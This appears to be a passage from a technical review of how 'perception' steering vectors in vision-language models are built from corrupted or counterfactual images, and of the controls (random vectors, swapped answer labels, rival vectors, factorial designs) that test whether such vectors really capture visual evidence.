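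*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three corruptions that leave little or nothing of the picture: random pixels, a black image and a white image. In Qwen3-VL-4B, patching the text positions at all layers produced the right answer to 95% to 97% of questions about relations and locations with all three corruptions. For object recognition, the rate was 91.7% with black or white and 81.9% with noise. The paper describes recovery as robust to the choice of corruption, which is fair for the overall pattern, but on recognition the patch failed more than twice as often with noise as with a uniform image. Recognition is also the task closest to what a "perception" vector is supposed to capture. Random pixels may add false visual content that a uniform image does not.

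Noise remains common. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces hallucination in four model families by adding Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to every visual token, which reduces accuracy to chance. The original causal tracing experiments on text also used three standard deviations.

### Which part of the damage matters

Even the same blur can have different effects depending on whether it is applied before or after the model resizes the image. InstructBLIP followed the picture in 78.7% of conflicts when the image was clean. The strongest blur reduced this to 76.9% when Vankadaru and DuTell applied it before resizing, and to 36.5% when they applied it afterwards. Two studies that report the same blur radius could therefore have subtracted quite different inputs. Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating the level of damage in pixels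 of the image that the model receives.

The location of the damage matters as much as its strength. A segmentation model outlined the object that contradicts expectation, which typically covered 10% to 11% of the image. Blurring only this object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model. Graying an equally large region elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13 logits.

When a whole picture is corrupted, about nine tenths of the damaged pixels have little bearing on the answer, but all of them can contribute to the difference vector. ICT's second set of vectors is better targeted because the noise covers only the named object.

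Graying the whole picture also has a larger effect than the sum of graying the object and graying the background separately. In LLaVA-1.5, graying the object lowered the margin by 0.47 and graying everything else lowered it by 0.09, a total of 0.56, while graying the whole picture lowered it by 0.80. The whole-picture effect was larger than the sum on all eight models in this comparison, though only slightly on two. Colour in one part of the picture seems to partly make up for its absence in another. Adding an object vector to a background vector would therefore not reproduce the effect of corrupting the whole picture.

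The object's importance also depends on the question. On ordinary photographs with yes/no questions, graying the object shifted the margin of three LLaVA models about as much as graying the rest of the picture. Without an image, the models mostly gave a default "yes" or "no" rather than an answer based on what they had learned about the object. A corruption designed for the eagle and the parrot may therefore not isolate the relevant evidence on a test like POPE.

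### Restoring a blurred object and enhancing a clean one

Vankadaru and DuTell next took heavily blurred images and restored only the contradicting object. This raised the share of answers that followed the picture by 10 to 35 percentage points on all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little.

Nothing similar worked on clean images. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast was expected to help, but across six settings and nine models the share changed by between −4.5 and +0.8 points. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the margin, but enlarging it by half did not raise the margin. Cropping the picture to the object made eight of the nine models follow the object less often.

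This asymmetry matters because researchers usually build a "perception" vector from one comparison and use it for another. If g(h) is the margin that results from an activation h, the clean and corrupted runs reveal

g(h_clean) − g(h_corrupted),

which is the gain from repairing damage. Adding the vector to a clean input depends instead on

g(h_clean + λd) − g(h_clean).

With λ = 1, the two are equal if the margin rises linearly along d. The object edits suggest that the margin levels off near the clean image, where the object is already clear enough to recognise. A vector that repairs perception on a blurred photograph may therefore not improve it on a sharp one. If the vector still changes the answers on the sharp photograph, it is more likely to be doing so through another effect, such as weaker reliance on the prior or a bias towards one answer.

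The argument is not conclusive, because adding a vector, unlike sharpening pixels, can produce activations that no picture would. When Vankadaru and DuTell intervened inside the model by tripling how far the outputs of 20 selected attention heads departed from their averages, 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior switched to match the picture, which pixel edits could not achieve. But the selected heads were less reliable on ViLP, where they beat randomly chosen heads on only five of nine models.

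### How many directions carry the evidence

A single difference vector can represent visual evidence well only if the evidence lies mostly along one direction, or a few. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this at the image positions of three LLaVA models. They found the 256 of 4,096 directions along which the activations varied most, and patched only the components of the gray copy's activations along those directions into the clean run. For comparison, they patched 256 random directions drawn from the space spanned by the top 1,024.

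| | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the 256 main directions | 93% | 71% | 98% |
| Effect of graying that they reproduced | 63% | 69% | 67% |
| Variance in the 256 random directions | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| Effect of graying that they reproduced | 17% | 24% | 17% |

In these models the evidence is spread widely across the image activations, so one averaged vector could hold only a small part of it. If the model stored the evidence in a special subspace, that subspace would reproduce more of the effect than its share of the variance. The main directions reproduced no more than their share, and random directions reproduced about as much of the effect relative to the variance they held. A single direction found with a probe reproduced none of the effect.

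ICT and DMAS instead take their vectors from the last token, where visual evidence may be more concentrated once it has arrived. But Vankadaru and DuTell could not separate this evidence from the language prior at the answer position. They compared the 256 main directions in runs without an image with the 256 main directions in runs with one. In LLaVA-1.5, setting either group to its average reversed 23.9% of the answers that had followed the prior. They had expected the directions from text-only runs to be specific to the prior, but this prediction failed on all three models. *Revis* found a similar overlap between its visual and language-prior vectors. The overlap suggests that removing the image will usually produce a vector that mixes visual evidence with the prior.

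### Pairs of undamaged images

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* uses pairs of counterfactual images instead of blur or noise. It builds the pairs from labelled datasets by changing one label and keeping the others, so a puppy lying on grass is paired with a goat lying on grass. Other pairs show an angry face and a happy one, or the same kind of object in two states. The model answers a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and the researchers patch activations from the run on one image into the run on the other.

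The type of corruption changed which layers appeared important. In BLIP, an early vision-language model, and in LLaVA-1.5, semantic pairs gave large effects in the middle feed-forward layers, while Gaussian noise on the images gave a noticeable effect only in the last feed-forward layer. The reverse happened for factual recall in text, where noise made the middle layers stand out more than token replacement did. Noise therefore has no consistent bias that researchers could correct for.

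The pairs are more trustworthy because two kinds of them gave much the same pattern, even though their flaws are different. One kind consisted of photographs, which differ in background. For the other, an image generator repainted part of a picture, for example turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair, which can leave artefacts such as extra fingers. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* also bases its case for the pairs partly on earlier work that found middle layers important. That argument is weak because the best-known of those findings came from causal tracing with noise.

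The paper treats differences in background as harmless because image encoders recognise objects in many settings. These differences may not affect the model's answer, but a difference vector includes every change in the activations, even those that don't affect the answer. Averaging removes background differences that vary at random, but not consistent ones, as would occur if most of the puppies were indoors and most of the goats were outdoors.

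*V-SEAM* (2025) narrows the change further by editing one unit of meaning in a picture. A language model first writes a counterfactual version of the question to specify what should change, and people check the result.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in the colour of one object, such as the blue and yellow bananas. Across their ten models, the average distance between the two images' activations was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones, with the ratio above 1 in some models and below 1 in others. This agrees with their finding that models encode the colour even when they answer wrongly. But the distance reflects every difference between the two images, not only colour, as they acknowledge, so the colour probes are more specific evidence.

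Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that patching only the last token changed at most 1% of answers from the visible colour to the expected one, and concluded that this standard method from text models fails when a model receives images. The results from Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that it failed because the patched layers were too early. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose their layers from the point where the logit lens starts to favour the visible colour, which in LLaVA-1.5 is around layer 13 or 14. At that depth, Vankadaru and DuTell reproduced about 90% of the effect of graying when they used the image positions, but only 3% to 4% when they used the answer position. Ten layers later, they reproduced over 70% at the answer position.

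The effect of steering with the average difference between counterfactual and ordinary images also depended on the layer. In InternVL2, the vector raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 and by no more than 0.3 at layer 26. The researchers tried five layers and reported the best result, which somewhat favours the method.

### One image and two instructions

The cleanest contrast changes the prompt and keeps the image the same. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 counterfactual images with questions that have one answer according to the image and another according to general knowledge. The model answers each question twice, once with a prompt to consider only the image and once with a prompt to ignore it. Because the image is the same in both runs, a difference between their activations can't come from lost detail or unfamiliar input.

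Six models without extra training were poor at this. On average they preferred the right answer under both instructions for only 14.7% of the images. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on one type of question, and then trained a single direction u so that swapping the activation's component along u between the two runs would also swap the answer. To steer the original models, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set that component to a constant c:

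new activation = h − (h · u)u + cu.

Using one value of c to stand for the image and another for general knowledge raised the score to 37.7%, while a random direction scored 5.9%. Without an instruction, the model receives the same prompt twice, so a direction with no effect would score zero. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the random direction's low score as a sign that it disrupts the model.

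The learned direction also worked on types of question that it was not trained on, so it can't just encode particular answers. It appears to encode whether the model relies on the picture or the prior, not the model's perception of the picture. It may also encode traces of the wording, since "consider only" and "ignore" are different instructions.

To check perception separately, Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the visual tokens at the last layer. They trained it only on ordinary images and tested it on animals with the wrong number of legs. Between 93% and 98% of the redrawn animals had the altered number, although the three models almost never reported that number. This is strong evidence that the models encode the number of legs. It doesn't show that the information reached the answer, because no further layer reads the last layer's visual tokens.

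The contrasts compare as follows.

| Contrast | What stays the same | What changes besides the content of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and degraded copy | Scene, layout, question | Image quality, often confidence and familiarity |
| Ordinary and recoloured object | Object, question, most of the quality | How unusual the picture is, traces of editing |
| Photographs that differ in one label | The other labels, question, general quality | Background, lighting, viewpoint |
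| One image with opposite instructions | Every pixel, the question | Wording of the instruction, the answer it asks for |

Better-controlled contrasts do not capture the ability to see animals. The difference between a puppy image and a goat image contains less about image quality, but it represents one animal as opposed to another. The contrast between instructions contains no information about perception, because it holds perception fixed.

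### Baselines in feature attribution

Researchers who study feature attribution, which scores how much each pixel contributes to an output, have faced the same problem for longer. They often test a method by removing the pixels it scores highest and measuring how fast the output falls. Removing pixels means replacing them with something else, called the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking changed substantially with the baseline.

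Two corruptions of the same image can provably rank its pixels differently, even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has weight 1 and value 5, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Setting them to zero changes the output by 5 and 3, so the first pixel looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second looks more important. Both rankings are correct, because zeroing measures how much a pixel's current value contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that pixel.

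The same reasoning applies to difference vectors. In a linear network with h(x) = Wx, replacing the image with zeros gives d = Wx, which depends entirely on the picture. Adding noise ξ gives

d = Wx − W(x + ξ) = −Wξ,

which contains nothing from the picture. Real networks are not linear, and noise does hide detail from them. But any visual content in a vector made with purely additive noise must come from that nonlinearity, while the direct effect of the noise is always present.

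Picard and colleagues also measured how much information each baseline removed and how far it moved images from those the network normally receives. The baselines that removed the most information also moved the images furthest, and filling the gaps with a generative model didn't solve this trade-off. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted a class even when given only the baseline. So a "blank" input can have content of its own, which the subtraction includes with its sign reversed. As an alternative, Picard and colleagues optimised an image to bring the network's activations just before the output close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but the image has to be computed separately for every network.

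### Recovery from the corruption

Even with a fixed corruption, the difference vector changes from layer to layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* studied this in five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which often answered correctly despite missing, replaced or misspelled words. In early layers, restoring clean activations had the greatest effect at the damaged words. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged words and finally to the position where the model produces its answer. Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar path for images. The same thing happened in a small transformer trained only on undamaged number sequences, so a model can recover from damaged input without being trained on it.

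In that small transformer, activations at the answer position stayed closer in direction to those of the clean run when the model recovered than when it failed. An average over many pairs can therefore give the failures extra weight in late layers. Suppose all the last-layer differences point in the same direction, with length 1 for the 80% of prompts where the model recovers and length 8 for the 20% where it fails. The average has length 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, and two thirds of it comes from the failures. A vector from an early layer, before recovery, would weight the prompts more evenly.

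The paper also added growing fractions of the corrupted-minus-clean difference to the clean activation and compared the effect on the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction. The prediction was close at a quarter of the difference but much worse at the full difference, especially for prompts on which the model failed. At a quarter of the difference, the error for these prompts was about twice the error for prompts on which the model recovered, and at the full difference it was about four times as large.

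The paper attributes this to stronger curvature along the path in failed cases, and argues that larger differences alone would have kept the ratio constant. But larger differences alone could also raise the ratio, because a longer difference reaches the strongly curved region at a smaller fraction of its length. Either explanation is a problem for steering, because a difference vector's effect at low strength does not reliably predict its effect at full strength, and the prediction is worst for the inputs that the corruption damaged most.

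## Which controls can tell perception from its correlates?

No way of corrupting the input removes every correlate of perception, so researchers also need controls that test the finished vector. Most of these come from work on text-only language models, but they also apply to images.

### Random vectors of matched length

The most common control adds a random vector of the same length as the learned one. If the random vector changes the behaviour as much, the effect comes from merely disturbing the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran this control on four language models and seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, at 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength. The learned vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random vectors.

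The second average is not very informative, because random directions are as likely to weaken a behaviour as to strengthen it. Their effects would average to about zero even if each one were large, so the spread matters more. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this spread with 320 random vectors in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A vector meant to reduce flattery shifted the gap between two answers by 4.23 logits, while 95% of the random vectors shifted it by less than 2.35 and none reached 4.23.

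Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For a small step c along a direction v, the change in the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is about

½ × c² × vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each random vector until it disturbed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did. Raj used the same kind of matching as an extra control, and the learned vectors still had much larger effects.

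Comparing a learned vector with random vectors can't show which part of the learned vector causes its effect. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, and in *SteerCheck* their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014. The noise vector in the earlier worked example contained 3 units of perception, 2 of confidence and 6 of familiarity. A random vector contains almost none of the three, so if the noise vector outperforms it, that shows only that at least one of them matters.

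A stricter control keeps the original pairs but swaps their two members at random in about half of them before averaging. For a corruption vector, this would mean subtracting clean from noisy in those pairs. Four of 320 such shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the learned one, enough for the learned vector to fail the test that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four had cosines of at least 0.80 with the learned vector, so they were close copies of it. The typical size of this cosine is about

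A = (typical length of a pair's difference along the average direction) / (typical total length of a pair's difference),

where "typical" means the root mean square. Using more pairs doesn't reduce it. If each pair's difference consists of a shared part of length 7 and a perpendicular part of length 7 that varies from pair to pair, A is 7/√98, or 0.71. Noise affects every pair in much the same way, so shuffling may be a poor control for noise vectors.

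### Swapped answer labels

A vector can also pass the random control because it favours a particular word or letter. To test for this, researchers keep the vector fixed and change how the model must express its answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran this test on questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters. If A now stands for "expected", a vector for the judgement "expected" should favour A, while a vector for the letter would still favour C.

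With the original letters, steering shifted the score by 4.63 towards the intended answer. Under the five other assignments, it shifted the score by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the old letter, but only by −0.97 to 2.18 towards the intended meaning. These figures already exclude the average effect of random vectors of the same length, so the random control did not reveal the problem.

Gao and colleagues then varied the assignment of letters, the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) and the order of the rows, which gave 108 combinations. The effect depended more on a symbol's place in its sequence than on its row on the page. They also found the directions in which small changes to the activation most affect the choice between letters. The component along these directions made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

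Vectors don't always follow letters. In the 108 combinations, the Qwen model's vectors followed meaning more than letters. On a different dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed meaning under all five reassignments.

To test a "perception" vector, researchers could let "A" mean "the dog is present" in half the questions and "the dog is absent" in the other half. This would rule out a vector that favours the token "yes" or "A", but not one that favours the meaning "the object is present" whatever the picture shows.

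### Questions the model already answers correctly

Applying the vector to questions that the model already gets right can expose such a bias. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tested this on a small Llama model that judged whether one statement follows from another. The model answered "entailment" almost every time and recognised none of 4,957 contradictions. It correctly inferred from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also inferred from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice.

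A vector made from successes minus failures raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%, while random vectors of the same length changed nothing. When the researchers added the same vector on rules the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false "contradiction" answers out of 500. Adding the vector only at the answer word reproduced the full gain, and adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none, so the vector changed the label without changing the reasoning.

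The evidence about weaker steering is inconsistent. The paper says that no strength repaired the contradictions without damaging the other rules, but its table lists 100% accuracy on the whole dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a label bias, though. Suppose the logit for "entailment" exceeds the logit for "contradiction" by 6 when "entailment" is correct and by 2 when it is wrong. Subtracting 4 from this difference on every question makes all the answers correct, and subtracting 8 turns them all into "contradiction". Researchers should therefore repeat this control at several strengths and compare each result with the effect of a constant shift.

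The equivalent for images is to build a vector from objects the model missed and apply it to questions where the model correctly said an object was absent. A confidence vector could still pass this test, because it strengthens correct answers without changing them.

### A competing target

Another control compares the vector with one built the same way for a rival target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* built one vector for Kantian ethics, where the rightness of an act depends on the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, where it depends on the welfare the act produces. Each vector was the average activation under an instruction to apply that framework, minus the average activation under a neutral instruction. Another language model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 on both frameworks.

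Instructions in the prompt separated the frameworks clearly. They moved answers towards the requested framework relative to its rival by between 0.75 and 1 point. In the main experiment, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score, and often produced the same answer word for word. The two vectors can be written as

v_Kant = s + d and v_util = s − d,

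where s is their shared part and d is half their difference. The direction of d held only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The rest resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework.

A random vector contains neither s nor d, so outperforming it can't show which of them caused the effect. The rival vector contains the same s, so s largely cancels when the two are compared. Random vectors also weren't neutral here. At the framework vectors' full length, they lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Comparison with a rival vector can also give a positive result, as it did when vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, each moved answers towards their own tone. At twice their natural length, these vectors produced 25% to 40% of the separation that instructions produced.

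For perception, the rival vector could come from pictures with equally strong noise on an unimportant part of the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise on the object gives (3, 2, 6) for perception, confidence and familiarity, and noise on the background gives (0, 1, 6). Then d is (1.5, 0.5, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the perception axis but a squared length of only 2.5, compared with 49 for the object vector. If both vectors improved the model's answers equally, the gain would come from what they share, which here is mostly familiarity. If only the object vector helped, familiarity couldn't explain the gain, but the extra loss of confidence still could.

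### Removing a confound by projection

Projection removes a suspected confound from the vector, so researchers can see whether the effect survives. In the experiment by Xenos and colleagues with a deliberately skewed mix of topics, removing the known topic direction restored the lost performance. Their own method does nearly as well without topic labels. For each concept c, it computes a matrix S_c that records how far the activations spread in every direction from a common centre. It then forms

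S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how strongly to penalise shared variation, and keeps only the part of the steering vector along the directions in which this difference is largest.

For example, suppose activations for the target concept have a spread of 9 along a topic axis and 4 along the concept's own axis, while activations for other concepts have spreads of 9 and 1. With r = 1, the differences are 0 and 3, so the method keeps the concept axis. A principal component analysis of the target alone would choose the topic axis, because 9 is larger than 4. In the skewed experiment, the method reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071.

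With only clean and noisy pictures, the common centre lies halfway between the two groups, so the average shift between them adds equally to both spreads and cancels when r = 1. The method would then keep directions along which clean pictures vary more than noisy ones do. That pattern could come from differences in content but not from uniform grain, so the idea seems worth testing on images.

Projection can remove only confounds that researchers name or that the comparison groups also contain. Steering with the removed part and the remainder separately is a more informative test. Gao and colleagues did this with the letter-sensitive part of their vectors.

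### Vectors from changed answers only

Flip-Direction Steering tries to isolate the damage that matters by using only corruptions that changed the model's answer. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made slight changes to images, such as a small shift in exposure, and kept the copies that changed the answer. They subtracted the original's activation from the copy's at the last prompt token and found the eight main directions of these differences. When the model later processes an altered image, the method weakens the activation along those directions, but only at words where the model is unsure.

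The score combines three rates: how often the model keeps its answer on original images, how often it keeps its answer on altered images that hadn't changed it, and how often it returns to its original answer on altered images that had. Across 18 settings with two models, the method averaged 2.8 points higher than the best competing method in each setting. The comparison favored the method because the researchers chose its layer and strength for each setting but ran two of the three competitors with their recommended parameters.

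The unmodified model recovers 0% of the changed answers by definition, so almost any disturbance will recover some. For Qwen3-VL-8B on science questions with altered image exposure, visual contrastive decoding recovered 60.7% and Flip-Direction Steering recovered 64.5%. Applying eight random directions at the same words would show how much of the recovery depends on the learned directions.

To test whether selecting changed answers matters, Jung and colleagues built the directions for Gemma 3 in three ways:

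| Difference used | Score on robot scenes | Score on medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that changed the answer − original | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| Copy that left the answer unchanged − original | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Copy that changed the answer − copy that didn't | 68.8 | 64.6 |

Both kinds of copy moved the activations about equally far (15.2 and 15.6 on average), so the size of the shift doesn't explain the advantage of changed answers. Selecting for changed answers helped considerably on robot scenes but added only 2.1 points on medical images, so most of the benefit on medical images didn't require a changed answer.

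The last row comes closest to separating damage from its consequence, because both copies are damaged and the general effects of damage should largely cancel. If the useful part were specific to the changed answer, this difference should have worked best, but it scored lower than the first row on both datasets. The general effects of damage therefore seem to contribute to the method's success. However, the researchers chose the layer and strength for the first row and reused them for the other two, which puts those two at a disadvantage.

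The method could also be selecting cases of low confidence. When an altered image made the model choose a different word, the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely words was below 0.3 in 93.0% of cases, compared with 11.7% when the word stayed the same. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a small shift in probabilities can reverse only a close choice. The chance of a changed answer varied only between 0.48 and 0.60 with the size of this gap on the original image, which is evidence against the method mainly selecting uncertain questions. But Jung and colleagues didn't match the altered images that changed the answer with those that didn't for confidence, so the two groups could still differ in how far the model's confidence fell.

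The selection also doesn't target perception itself, because the original answer counts as correct even when it is wrong. Some of the changes therefore go from a wrong answer to a right one. The directions are better described as marking instability in the answer than a loss of perception.

### A two-by-two design

A factorial design can separate the effect of noise from its effect on perception. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular axes, evidence for a dog and image quality. These invented numbers give the average activation for four groups of pictures:

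| | Clean | Noisy | Clean − noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog present | (5, 6) | (2, 0) | (3, 6) |
| Dog absent | (−3, 6) | (0, 0) | (−3, 6) |
| Present − absent | (8, 0) | (2, 0) | |

The three effects are:

- noise effect, the average of the two clean-minus-noisy differences: [(3, 6) + (−3, 6)] / 2 = (0, 6)
- object effect, the average of the two present-minus-absent differences: [(8, 0) + (2, 0)] / 2 = (5, 0)
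- interaction, the difference between the two clean-minus-noisy differences: (3, 6) − (−3, 6) = (6, 0)

The interaction measures the loss of perception. The dog's presence changes the activation by 8 units in clean pictures and by 2 in noisy ones, so noise removes 6 units of the difference that lets the model tell the two cases apart. A clean-minus-noisy vector averaged over all the pictures equals the noise effect, (0, 6), which reflects only image quality. If every picture contains the object, as in ICT's training pairs, the vector is the noise effect plus half the interaction, (0, 6) + (3, 0) = (3, 6). This vector includes some evidence for the dog, which steering would add even to pictures without one.

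The interaction can't be used directly as a perception vector either, because as a fixed vector it would push every picture towards "dog present". If the model answers "yes" when the picture contains a dog, the interaction would also include the preference for "yes", though swapping the answer labels between questions would remove that part. The noise effect could include something useful, such as a signal that makes later layers rely more on the picture.

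Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, ran a two-by-two experiment on models that receive image features both at the input and in later layers. They asked Qwen3-VL-32B about the direction of stripes. The model received a clean or mildly blurred picture at the input, and features in later layers that either matched that picture or showed the other direction. The table gives the share of answers that named the other direction.

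| | Input picture clean | Input picture blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Later features agree | 0% | 0% |
| Later features conflict | 20% | 81% |

The interaction is (81 − 0) − (20 − 0) = 61 points. With agreeing features, blur changed no answers and only slightly lowered the log-odds of the correct answer, from 19.6 to 18.5. But it greatly increased the influence of the conflicting features. A clean-minus-blurred vector from this model could therefore contain a change in how the model weighs its sources, even though the model's accuracy stayed at 100%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the strongest blur reduced the influence of the later features.

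An interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. For example, if a model is already certain, a large change in its logits may not change any answers. Du and colleagues found the interaction in both answers and log-probabilities, so the answer threshold alone didn't create it. The interaction also persisted when the model answered with numbered options (61 points) and when the researchers reversed the numbering (47 points).

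### A test sequence for a perception vector

Five tests would cover the main alternatives for a vector that someone claims represents perception. The layer and strength should stay fixed throughout.

1. Transfer to an unseen corruption. Build the vector from noisy pictures and add it to blurred or darkened ones in which the same objects are hard to see. If the benefit disappears, the vector probably carries the trace of noise. If it remains, the vector contains something that the corruptions share, which could be lost content, lower confidence or general unfamiliarity. Jung and colleagues moved their directions between datasets and corruptions and lost between 0 and 9.8 points, but they kept the layer and strength chosen for each new setting, which makes the test easier to pass.

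2. A corruption that leaves the answer unaffected. Build a rival vector from pictures with noise on the background, scale it to disturb the output equally, and compare the two. If both help equally, the benefit comes from general signs of damage. If only the original helps, it depends on damage to relevant content or on the resulting change in confidence. The corruption should leave the answer's log-odds nearly unchanged as well as the answer itself, and the stripe experiment shows that even this doesn't guarantee unchanged processing.

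3. Matched confidence. Rebuild the vector from pairs in which the model is equally confident on the clean and corrupted pictures, although the corruption hides relevant content. If the benefit survives, a change in confidence can't be its main source. If it disappears, confidence is the likely explanation, provided that the matched pairs lost as much content as the others. The severely darkened photographs described earlier would suit this test.

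4. A constant output shift. Replace the vector with one number added to the "yes" logit, tuned on the same validation questions, and repeat the comparison with swapped labels. If the constant does as well, as it did against contrastive decoding on POPE, the score provides no evidence of better perception. If the vector does better, its effect must vary between questions in a useful way, though that variation could still come from confidence.

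5. Separate effects on correct and incorrect answers. Count the changes separately for correct "yes", correct "no", wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. Better perception should correct both kinds of error, an answer bias corrects one kind at the expense of the other, and greater confidence changes few answers. If the vector corrects both kinds, repeat the count with each question paired with the wrong picture, where the corrections should disappear.
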